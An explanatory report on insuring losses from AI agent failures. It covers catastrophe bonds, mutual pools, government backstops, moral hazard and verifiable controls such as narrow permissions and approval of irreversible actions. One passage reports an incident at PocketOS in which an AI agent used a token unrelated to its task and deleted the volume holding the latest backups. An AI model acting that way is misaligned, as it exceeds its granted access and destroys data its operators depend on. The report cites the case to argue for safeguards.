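With a catastrophe bond, investors take the place of the reinsurer. Morningstar's *Catastrophe Bond Fund Guide* explains that their money goes into a reserve fund and earns regular interest. If the defined disaster occurs, the fund pays claims and the investors lose some or all of their principal. Otherwise they get all of it back when the bond matures.

Because the fund holds the full $100m from the start, the insurer doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay later. But holding the full amount is expensive. The lawyer Brad Adderley points out in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* that a traditional reinsurer can take on more risk with the same capital because it doesn't have to set aside the whole limit of every contract.

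For bearing the risk, investors earn a spread, which is the interest they receive above a safe rate. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss. Here is how the multiple affects the illustrative premium, leaving out the legal and modelling costs of issuing a bond.

| Who covers the layer | Cost of the layer per year | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer, with its own capital | about $11m | $26,350 |
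| Investors, at a multiple of 4 | $4m | $19,450 |
| Investors, at a multiple of 8 | $8m | $23,450 |
| Investors, at a multiple of 15 | $15m | $30,450 |

For natural disasters, investors appear to charge well under eleven times the expected loss. Moneycab reports that the Swiss Re index of catastrophe bonds returned 7.7 per cent a year from February 2002 to March 2026. Artemis, a trade publication, quotes an average loss to investors of 0.84 per cent a year. Without those losses, the bonds would have returned about 8.5 per cent a year, part of it ordinary interest on the money in the reserve funds. Even if all of that return had been a reward for risk, the illustrative bond would cost $8.5m a year.

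The spread that cat bond investors earn for taking insurance risk fell in October 2026 to its lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). Loss multiples also kept shrinking in the first half of the year (Willard, 2026, *As cat bond loss multiples tighten*), and the rating agency AM Best urged investors to be choosier. The illustrative layer would be a fairly normal size of risk for cat bond investors, since new bonds cluster at expected losses of 1 to 3 per cent a year (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond market breadth expands*).

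An insurer of AI agents would probably pay more than these prices suggest. Artemis reports that in the first half of 2026, first-time issuers paid an average multiple of expected loss 38 per cent higher than established issuers did. With that surcharge, the bond saves the insurer money only if established issuers pay less than about eight times the expected loss.

Investors may also reject the insurer's estimate of the expected loss. If they thought the model had a 3 per cent chance of failing and charged four times the expected loss, the bond would cost $12m. The insurer, which believes the chance is 1 per cent, would calculate that price as twelve times the expected loss and keep the layer. But if the investors were right, keeping it would cost $12.7m, slightly more than the bond.

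### Writing a trigger for agent failure

A bond can pay according to the insurer's own claims. The payouts would closely match the insurer's losses, but investors would have to trust how it chooses customers and settles claims, and lawsuits over agents could outlast the bond. Adderley says he worked on four or five deals in 2025 that would have passed liability insurance to investors, and that only two reached the market. He blames the time such deals take and uncertainty about tail risk.

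The other approach is to pay according to an outside measurement, such as wind speed. Investors can check the measurement quickly, but the payment may be larger or smaller than the actual loss, or there may be no payment at all. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk.

Agent failures have no equivalent of wind speed that could trigger a payout. The closest precedent covers cloud outages, whose length anyone can measure. Reinsurance News' *Catastrophe bond issuance hits $6.7bn in Q1'26 after record 2025* mentions a $35m private deal of this kind by the reinsurer Hannover Re. In the illustrative scenarios, though, a model that goes offline for a day costs only $12m, too little to reach the layer. The $150m loss comes from a model that stays online and makes bad decisions, so a trigger based on outages wouldn't pay out when the insurer most needed the money.

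If the trigger works in four out of five such shocks, the insurer has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of facing $160m of claims without the bond's $100m. Value at risk at 0.5 per cent would again leave out a loss this rare, so a regulator relying on it might treat the bond as nearly perfect protection.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a government programme would need to define in advance: the kind of model failure that counts, the total loss that activates the programme, and the authority that certifies the event. A bond needs similar terms, and each is hard to write. For example, a provider may update a model several times before anyone notices a defect, so the parties must decide whether that counts as one failure or several. The provider also controls much of the evidence about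 what went wrong.

Vague terms can delay payment for years. Merck's dispute with its insurers over NotPetya involved about $1.4bn, and CSIS notes that the parties settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A small insurer might not survive waiting that long for $100m.

### When investors' other assets fall too

Pension funds and other investors like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely cause stock market crashes, but an AI disaster might cause one. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI companies have accounted for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. They argue that a catastrophic failure could cause a sudden loss of confidence in which share prices fall and credit tightens.

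Suppose an investor holds $95m of shares and $5m of catastrophe bonds. A hurricane that wipes out the bonds costs the investor $5m. If an AI disaster wipes out the bonds and shares also fall by 20 per cent, the investor loses $24m. Investors who expect this will demand a higher return on AI bonds than on hurricane bonds with the same expected loss. Insurers and reinsurers have the same problem, because their investments could lose value just as claims arrive.

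The objection is much weaker for the illustrative layer. A $160m loss would hardly move the stock market unless it changed investors' view of AI companies in general. Bondholders might even welcome a new kind of risk, since Artemis reports that American hurricanes account for about 75 per cent of their market's exposure. The danger to other assets grows with the size of the disaster, so the objection matters most for the losses that insurers most want to pass on.

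The money available is also limited. Moneycab puts outstanding catastrophe bonds at nearly $65bn in mid-2026. New issues reached a record $11.3bn in the second quarter, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q2 2026* (2026). But Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, and cyber insurers have had far longer than AI insurers to develop models that investors can examine.

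#### Whether a bond would reveal the price of an AI catastrophe

Some researchers hope that trading in AI catastrophe bonds would reveal how likely a disaster is, because investors with good information would buy or sell until the price reflected what they knew. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to do an expensive risk assessment before the first bond went on sale.

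The price would also be hard to interpret. A spread of 8 per cent could mean a 2 per cent chance of disaster at a multiple of four, or a 1 per cent chance at a multiple of eight. Changes in the spread might be more informative, as long as investors' appetite for risk stayed the same. But spreads on ordinary disasters are currently falling as well, so that appetite has clearly changed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

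Model providers could face some of the largest claims, but reports suggest they have little insurance for them. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, says OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced.

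For comparison, a copyright settlement with authors cost Anthropic $1.5bn. teiss' *OpenAI, Anthropic eye investor funds to settle AI lawsuits, FT reports* says that Anthropic was using some of its own funds for potential settlements. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures.

A captive can organise a company's savings and buy reinsurance, but it doesn't spread risk on its own. If OpenAI put $1bn into a captive, the group would have no more money to pay claims than before. CSIS describes a captive as a partition within a company's finances, and says Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some online risks since the 2010s.

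Anthropic warns in the filing for its planned share sale that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The reported coverage limits support this warning, although companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

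A developer with enough cash can sensibly pay for most losses itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts Anthropic's funds at about $131bn, more than 80 times the copyright settlement. But it also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, which means much of the cash is already earmarked. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that the largest developers' potential liabilities run into the tens or even hundreds of billions. Those insurers have an interest in selling cover, and potential liabilities aren't expected losses. Still, self-insurance would fail when victims most needed it, because a disaster could destroy both the developer's business and its ability to raise money.

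Even a well-insured provider might not pay for the illustrative shock. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other providers have similar terms. If each illustrative firm pays its provider $20,000 a year, the 300 firms hit by a defect could recover at most $6m of their $150m loss. Providers make an exception for intellectual property claims, but a wrong payment or a deleted database would normally fall under the cap.

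### Mutual insurance for developers or deployers

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. The members would cover each other's catastrophic losses, with help from traditional insurers and reinsurers. Their main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an American mutual that also inspects its members' power plants. Nuclear Electric mostly covers its members' own losses, whereas a mutual for AI developers would have to cover large liabilities to other people.

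A developers' mutual would have very few members. If five developers each promised up to $2bn after an accident at any of them, the pool would hold up to $10bn, or $8bn if the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt. A serious accident could also bring new rules, lawsuits and lost customers for the other four, so they might struggle to pay their contributions when due. Heavy-tailed losses make such a small pool even riskier. Careful members might refuse to share losses with a competitor they considered reckless, unless the mutual could charge that competitor more or expel it.

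In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes separate mutual pools for different industries, modelled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs that shipowners began to form in 1855 to share liability for accidents such as collisions and spills. Afroze argues that companies with similar risks would encourage each other to operate safely and would make sure that victims receive compensation.

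Industry pools could have many more members than a club of frontier developers. But firms in one industry often buy the same software, so a pool of 1,000 hospitals or banks could easily have most of its members using one model, as in the illustrative portfolio. Such a pool would need reinsurance from outside its industry, as would any insurer with that concentration.

Shipowners also have a strong reason to stay in a club. Nearly all major oil ports require liability cover. In 2012, sanctions that cut off this insurance stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude, according to CSIS. An AI firm can usually operate without insurance. Unless customers or the law required membership, the safest firms might stay out and leave the pool with the riskiest ones.

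### The three layers of Price-Anderson

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved the membership problem for American nuclear power by law. According to CSIS, insurers had made clear they wouldn't cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay. The sizes in the table are for the current scheme and come from Trout and colleagues.

| Layer | Size | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | First $500m | The operator's insurers | As victims make valid claims |
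| Industry | Next $13bn | All reactor operators together | After the accident, through a bill to each operator |
| Government | Above that | Taxpayers | If Congress approves the money |

The industry layer comes to about $130m for each of roughly a hundred reactors. Operators owe this money only if damage from an accident exceeds the private insurance, so the scheme doesn't have to hold $13bn in advance, but it does depend on operators being able to pay later. It also gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at all the other reactors.

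The government's promise is weaker than an insurance policy, because the Act only commits Congress to consider how to compensate victims for losses above the private and industry layers. The Act also limits operators' liability to the sum of those two layers, which is a kind of subsidy because operators don't pay for losses above the limit.

Trout and colleagues credit the Act with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market and utilities enough cover to invest. They add that the scheme has earned the government a modest profit. That profit is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because no American accident has exhausted even the private layer of cover.

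CSIS considers the layers a good template but warns that AI risks are more dispersed than nuclear ones. Reactors are few, their locations are known and one federal agency supervises them. A defect in a model could cause losses through millions of connections to business systems, across firms with no common regulator. A law for AI would therefore have to decide whether the developer, the agent's builder or the deployer pays into each layer. There are also few developers, so each one's share could be large. If five had to supply a $13bn industry layer, each would owe $2.6bn, 20 times the amount per reactor. The richest could probably afford that, but a smaller rival might not.

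### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial insurers generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it. The attacks showed them how much they could owe. Trout and colleagues put the total economic loss at about $150bn in 2026 prices, including $14bn for deaths and $42bn for property. They attribute most of the rest to fear that changed how people spent, and say insurers' withdrawal made matters worse.

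The price of property insurance rose by only about 5 per cent, but insurers also added exclusions for terrorism. These exclusions harmed firms that had suffered no damage. Many bank loans required borrowers to have terrorism cover, so construction projects stopped when developers could no longer meet the terms of their loans, and airlines faced similar trouble.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the current rules, insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack, the government pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above a deductible equal to a fifth of its yearly premiums. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover money later through a surcharge on policies.

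Britain had already taken a different route after Provisional Irish Republican Army bombings in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market. In 1993 the government and insurers set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer that pays the government for a state guarantee. Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, and the American programme now includes cyberattacks certified as terrorism. Neither programme would cover an ordinary accident caused by an AI agent, because nobody intended an act of terrorism.

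### A federal layer for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI and introduce it in stages. Private insurers and developers would bear the first losses, an industry fund would pay next, and the government would pay only above that. CSIS recommends collecting incident data first, since Congress would otherwise have to guess how large each layer should be. CSIS says Trout and colleagues proposed an AI version with about $500m in private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. In their report, however, the similar figures of $500m and $13bn describe the nuclear scheme, and they call the proportions of their AI layers illustrative.

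Supporters of state backstops argue that private insurers return once they know the most they can lose. Terrorism and nuclear insurance both fit this pattern, but two cases don't prove that the backstops brought insurers back. Terrorism insurers might have returned anyway as years passed without another attack on the scale of those in 2001. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with $100bn of direct damage could cut economic output by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers pulled out. That estimate draws on cyber scenarios and the experience of 2001, so it is only a guess at the scale.

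The more persuasive argument for state backing is that the government already carries much of this risk, because it can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims or vital industries without help. If it explicitly commits to that help in advance, it can demand contributions, security measures and openness in return. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of frontier models, which no private company could produce.

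The illustrative portfolio shows why insurers would welcome a backstop. Suppose the government pays 80 per cent of the shock above a $5m deductible, roughly as the terrorism programme would. It pays $116m of the $150m loss, and the insurer pays the other $34m. The insurer needs much less capital, and the average premium falls from $26,350 to about $13,700.

Taxpayers now bear an expected cost of $1.16m a year and receive nothing for it, which is the subsidy critics object to. The backstop's effect on behaviour may be worse. Without it, a firm on the shared model pays $37,250 and a firm on a different model pays about $10,000. With it, the firm on the shared model pays about $15,450, so switching models would save it roughly $5,500 instead of $27,000. The insurer also has much less reason to limit how many customers depend on one provider.

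Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has generated moral hazard, and call the programme a straight subsidy. CSIS repeats the point, citing them, so the two reports don't count as independent evidence. The effect may also be larger for AI. A building's owner can do little to stop a terrorist attack, but a deployer can choose its model, its agent's permissions and its backups, so a deployer's carelessness can do more to raise losses.

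The insurance law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That isn't quite true, because the cheaper premium in the illustration changes firms' choices from the first day, even if the shared model never fails.

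Charging for the backstop would correct only part of this. If the government collected its $1.16m expected cost from the 600 firms on the shared model, each would pay about $1,930 more. Switching models would then save a firm about $7,400, still little more than a quarter of the original difference. To restore the rest, the government would have to charge extra when too many firms depend on one model, or refuse to cover insurers that let too many of their customers do so.

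## Using insurance to prevent agent failures

Reinsurers, bond investors and governments can take over part of the cost of an agent's failure, but neither this nor a correct premium makes the failure less likely. If 1,000 hypothetical firms each pay $10,600, the insurer can meet the claims from 20 independent failures a year, but the payments don't prevent any of those failures. The number falls only if the firms, or the companies that build their agents, change what they do.

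Suppose a firm could have an employee approve the three riskiest actions its agent proposes each day. This would cost about $2,200 a year in staff time and cut the yearly chance of a failure from 2 to 1.2 per cent, lowering the expected loss by $4,000. An uninsured firm would gain from the check. But a firm with full cover at a fixed price would pay the $2,200 while its insurer kept the $4,000, so it has a financial reason to skip the check, a problem known as moral hazard.

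Insured parties vary in how much they relax their precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. But people who buy more cover against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. Firms also usually keep much of the risk themselves. According to Trout and colleagues, insurance pays for only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach at a business with cyber cover. Insurance can also change how outsiders behave, since a criminal may expect a larger ransom from a victim whose insurer will pay it.

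Insurance encourages customers to take less care, so an insurer reduces losses overall only if its efforts prevent more losses than this carelessness causes. To find out when that happens, Trout compares losses with insurance to what they would have been without it.

### The insurer's levers

The most direct way for an insurer to encourage prevention is to offer a discount. In the example, both sides gain if the insurer takes between $2,200 and $4,000 off the premium of a firm that adopts the approval step. But the insurer has to know that the firm carries out the step, or every firm will claim the discount.

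A deductible works without inspection, but it has to be large. With a $50,000 deductible, the approval step saves the firm only $400 a year in expected payments. The deductible would have to reach about $275,000, more than half of each loss, before the step paid for itself. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers do much to reduce losses, argue that a deductible is an absence of insurance. Trout accepts part of this but replies that even small deductibles can have an outsized effect on behaviour.

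Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover and refuse a claim if the firm did not take it. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. A condition gives firms a stronger incentive than a small discount, but it can leave an honest firm without cover over a minor lapse. A fair condition would let the insurer refuse a claim only when the missing precaution contributed to the loss.

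An audit gives the insurer better information than a questionnaire. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power plants' liability, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants, and their ratings affect the premium. This much scrutiny is too expensive for small policies, since a $5,000 audit would use almost half of an illustrative firm's premium. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100m receive a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

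An audit can be out of date within weeks if the firm changes its agent, so there is a case for monitoring the agent during the policy. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30 per cent safer still. Trout and colleagues want cloud hosts and model providers to supply similar data about agents. Insurers may hesitate to do more than collect data, because courts can hold them liable if they take on serious safety work for a customer and do it badly.

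Finally, an insurer can refuse to cover an agent. CSIS, citing a news report from April 2026, says that American state insurance commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies, which it calls "regulating by withdrawal". Refusal can stop a dangerous deployment if the firm's lenders or customers require insurance. Otherwise the firm runs the same agent uninsured, having learned nothing about how to make it safer.

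### Precautions that an insurer can verify

An insurer can check many of the controls around an agent, even though it can't easily judge whether the model has good intentions or will behave well in a new situation. A technician could test each of these controls in an afternoon.

| Precaution | How the insurer could check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Search for every credential the agent can reach, then have it attempt a forbidden action | The agent misuses access that it needs for its work |
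| Tested backups | Restore the data from a copy the agent cannot delete, and time the recovery | The outage still costs money, and a backup does not undo a leak |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Confirm that the software blocks the action until someone approves it, and submit some deliberately wrong requests | Tired reviewers approve everything |
| Spending caps | Have the bank confirm the cap and reject a test payment above it | The agent makes many payments below the cap, or causes losses other than spending |

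The first two checks would have been useful at PocketOS, where the agent found an unrelated token and deleted the volume that held the latest backups. A questionnaire could easily have missed both problems, because the firm did have backups and had not given the agent that token for its task.

A control pays for itself when

yearly cost < reduction in the yearly chance of failure × loss per failure.

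In the illustration, each approval takes two minutes and costs $2. Suppose the agent takes ten irreversible actions a day and that requiring approval for all ten would cut the chance of failure to 1 per cent. Reviewing all ten would cost $7,300 a year and save $5,000, so it isn't worthwhile. Reviewing only the three riskiest would cost $2,190 and save $4,000. Adding the other seven would cost another $5,110 and save another $1,000. These reductions in risk are invented, and Xu and colleagues' 72 per cent cut in expected shortfall also depended on an assumed effect of review.

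If a failure costs $5m instead, reviewing the other seven actions prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year, about twice what the review costs. But an insurer with a $500,000 limit still saves only $1,000, and the rest of the benefit goes to the firm or to the people it might have harmed, so the insurer has no financial reason to require the fuller review. Low limits protect insurers from tail losses but also remove much of their incentive to prevent them.

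### Evidence from other industries

Trout and colleagues collect cases in which they think insurers made a dangerous activity safer. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He also wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a general argument for such insurance, with AIUC's chief executive and another of its founders (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). He states that AIUC did not fund his 2025 article. The cases rest on published research that others can check, but the person who chose them has an interest in the answer.

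#### Anaesthesia

Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists were rising in the 1970s. Their professional society and their insurers responded with the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential claims files, looks for common causes of harm and turns the findings into recommended practices. Doctors who adopted them got premium reductions of 15 to 25 per cent. Trout and colleagues report that about one patient in 10,000 died in the 1970s, compared with one in 100,000 two decades later. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 per cent.

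Over those two decades, hospitals also bought monitors that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and drugs and training improved. The project may have sped up some of these changes, but hospitals would probably have made many of them anyway. The fall from 56 to 32 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a share can fall while the number of deaths stays the same. If 56 of 100 claims involve death or brain damage, and patients then bring 75 more claims for minor injuries, the share drops to 32 per cent.

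The tenfold fall in deaths is harder to explain away, and pooled claims plausibly helped doctors see patterns that no single hospital could. But that benefit comes from sharing data, and a regulator with the power to demand the same files could also have provided it. To isolate the effect of insurance, researchers would have to compare doctors who were offered the discount with similar doctors who weren't.

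#### Nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and sends operators report cards. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, covers only operators that belong to the institute, and the inspections affect their premiums. Trout and colleagues say that serious incidents have since declined sharply. Nuclear insurers have also kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests they believe the improvement is real.

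Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers when the accident happened, so insurance and inspections did not prevent it. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, but suggests that a mutual does better than an insurer owned by shareholders. However, the mutual, the institute and harsher regulation all followed the accident, and one industry's history can't separate their effects. The institute also relied on the federal regulator's power to close plants, and once forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the regulator.

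The other problem is that serious accidents are so rare that a long period without one could be due to chance. If 100 reactors averaged one serious accident per 2,000 reactor-years, they would have a 37 per cent chance of going 20 years without one, even if their safety never improved.

Peer pressure can also work against openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. Like the plant owners, AI developers in a mutual would share a reputation, so they might press each other either to be careful or to keep quiet about problems.

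#### Cyber insurance

The evidence from cyber insurance is that in 2020, loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) were 74 percentage points lower in the best quartile of large American insurers than in the worst. Trout and colleagues attribute this gap partly to better selection and control of risks.

A good loss ratio does not show that customers became safer, because an insurer can also improve its ratio by charging more, excluding expensive losses or turning away risky applicants. The firms it turns away will have just as many breaches with another insurer or with no insurance. Luck also has a large effect on the ratios. In a group of identical insurers, each with $10m in premiums and an average of five $1m claims a year, the quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios and the quarter with the highest would average about 57 percentage points apart by chance alone. Real large insurers have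 many more claims, which reduces the effect of luck, but their claims vary much more in size and often come in waves, which increases it. The 2020 gap appeared during one such wave, the surge in ransomware.

The driving study is better evidence than these three cases because it separates safer drivers' choice to accept monitoring from the change in their driving once monitored. An insurer of AI agents could run a similar test by offering approval software to a random half of its new customers. With 10,000 firms in each half and the failure rates from the earlier example, it would expect about 200 failures in one group and 120 in the other within a year, a difference far too large to be chance. Few insurers will have 20,000 such customers soon, so they would probably have to run the trial together.

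### What sceptics take from cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 meeting at which the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, reward firms that adopted them and update their requirements every year. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. They expect the same from AI liability insurance.

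#### Weak data

Companies didn't have to report most cyber incidents, so they often hid them, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers didn't foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, so they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums when it came. The problem may be worse for AI, because a victim may never find out whether an attacker used an AI tool. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will see enough incidents with agents to build reliable models.

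Trout and colleagues reply that data about agents' errors should be easier to share than data about breaches, because error rates don't help attackers or identify anyone. They add that the data go out of date within months, so an insurer gains little by keeping them private. This answers only part of the objection, because a firm whose agent deleted its customers' records still has good reason to hide the failure from those customers.

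Even when data exist, they may not show which precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff mention an IBM study in which 97 per cent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked access controls for their AI. How strongly this supports access controls depends on how many of all companies lacked them. If 90 per cent did, companies without controls were 3.6 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with them. If 97 per cent did, both groups were equally likely to suffer one. An insurer that records safeguards only after a claim can't tell these cases apart.

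#### Competition on price and convenience

Most cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires. A firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insists on a thorough one may lose the customer. Insurers set premiums mostly by revenue and industry, so a firm that invests in security pays about the same as one that doesn't.

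Trout describes a related argument from Abraham and Schwarcz, that competitors can take the benefit of an insurer's work. Suppose an insurer spends $6,000 helping a firm restrict its agent's permissions, which cuts the expected loss by $4,000 a year. The insurer must keep the customer for a year and a half to recover the money. If a rival wins the now safer firm with a lower premium at the first renewal, the insurer loses $2,000.

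Trout replies that insurers can influence firms through more than price. An insurer that can't measure how much safer a precaution makes a firm can still refuse to cover firms that lack it. Even a crude premium based on size and industry makes a risky activity more expensive, so firms may do less of it, although they won't do it more carefully. Reinsurers could also stop insurers from lowering their standards to compete. Reinsurers receive about half of all cyber premiums, so insurers would find it hard to ignore a minimum requirement from them.

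#### Secrecy after an incident

Insurers often supply the lawyers who manage a customer's response to a breach. Those lawyers may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because a claimant could later use the record in court. This improves the customer's legal position, but the insurer loses information it needs to prevent the next breach. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as part of a wider pattern in which insurers help customers limit their liability without reducing the risk of harm.

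Trout agrees that this is the worst way for insurance to fail, and proposes stricter liability as the remedy. If a firm has to pay whether or not it was careless, it gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Trout and colleagues would also let insurers require a technical report before settling a major claim, and have government reduce the legal risk of voluntary reporting. No single insurer can adopt these remedies alone, because they all depend on courts, legislators or whole industries changing their rules.

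#### Where the two sides overlap

Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than the titles suggest. They accept that insurers may do well with frequent and visible losses, such as self-driving car crashes, and Trout accepts that insurers make much less effort for small businesses than for large ones. Both accounts are consistent with insurers enforcing a few precautions that a technician can test, like those in the table, while having little influence on how model providers train their models. The sceptics' evidence is strongest where a safeguard's value depends on subtle details that no customer wants an outsider to examine.

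Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer the government to require incident reports, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to demand. Supporters of insurance give this difficulty more weight. Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, condensed from a 2012 law review article, argues that regulators generally know no more than the firms they oversee and aren't paid for results. However, a law can make every company report its failures, while an insurer can demand reports only from its own customers. The United States did not pass such a law for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

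### When a developer could not pay for the harm

Liability gives a firm a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $10bn has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1tn of harm. The expected harm is $10bn, but the developer's expected liability is only $100m, because it can lose no more than it owns.

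Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of this disaster and cost $500m. It would prevent $5bn of expected harm but save the developer only $50m in expected liability, so a company that cared only about money would reject it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation for that many deaths would bankrupt the developer, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even larger.

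Limited assets can also encourage spending on safety. If the developer spends $100m on a precaution, that money would have gone to victims anyway in the 1 per cent of cases where disaster occurs. The precaution costs the developer's owners about $99m on average, so the effect is tiny when disaster is unlikely.

Trout reports strong evidence from environmental damage that firms take less care when they can't pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help. In the research he cites, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless or at best helped slightly. For rare and serious damage, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, it seems to have reduced harm. This fits the theory, because a firm can usually pay for a minor spill itself, so insurance weakens its existing incentive to take care.

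### Compulsory insurance

A developer that could never pay for a disaster has little reason to buy insurance against one, because most of the benefit would go to the victims. A law could still require it to buy cover. The insurer would then charge for part of the harm in advance, and the developer could lower its premium by becoming safer.

The size of this effect depends on the amount of cover. In the next table, the developer can take the same $500m precaution. The insurer can verify the precaution, charges a premium equal to its own expected loss, and pays for losses before the developer does.

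| Required cover | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Would the saving justify $500m? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | No |
| $2bn | $60m | No |
| $20bn | $150m | No |
| $90bn | $500m | Just |

Trout treats about $20bn as the most that commercial insurers could cover, so a premium alone would not persuade this developer to take the precaution. The insurer would have to require it as a condition of cover. But the $500m precaution would save an insurer with $20bn at stake only $100m, so the insurer might not insist on it. Compulsory insurance works much better for a small company. With a $2bn requirement, victims could recover 21 times as much from a developer worth $100m, but only a fifth more from the developer worth $10bn.

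#### Two ways to write the law

Trout contrasts two designs. In the weaker one, many developers and deployers must buy about $100m of cover for a wide range of harms, with exclusions allowed. He expects insurers to compete for this business, make little effort to assess policyholders and exclude catastrophes. The largest developers could use captives (insurers they own themselves), which would leave their incentives almost unchanged.

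His preferred law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. It would require at least $2bn of cover, with no exclusions for those catastrophes and no use of captive insurers. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover for roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, so $300m of cover would cost $18m to $30m a year. He expects the ordinary market to fail much above $500m. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

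A single insurer of this kind would not have to fear that rivals would benefit from its safety work, and it could pay for research that helps every developer. Liability alone does not solve this free-rider problem, as a supporter of AI liability acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. But a single insurer might also prefer low standards. In negligence cases, courts often compare a firm's conduct with common practice in its industry, so an insurer that pays for a new safety method could make its other customers look careless. This danger is one of Trout's reasons for favouring strict liability.

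Compulsory liability insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, warns that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are legally liable for it. In the illustrative common shock, standard contract terms let the 300 affected firms recover at most $6m in total from their model provider. A law requiring the provider to buy $2bn of cover would not raise that limit unless it also changed those terms.

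If developers must buy cover, the insurer's refusal also amounts to a ban. That might be desirable when a developer is reckless, but it lets a private company, possibly one owned by the developer's competitors, shut it out of the market. Firms would need a way to appeal. Legislators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. According to Trout, this is in theory the better option when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance is better when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. AI developers usually have some control over both.

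### Punitive damages for near misses

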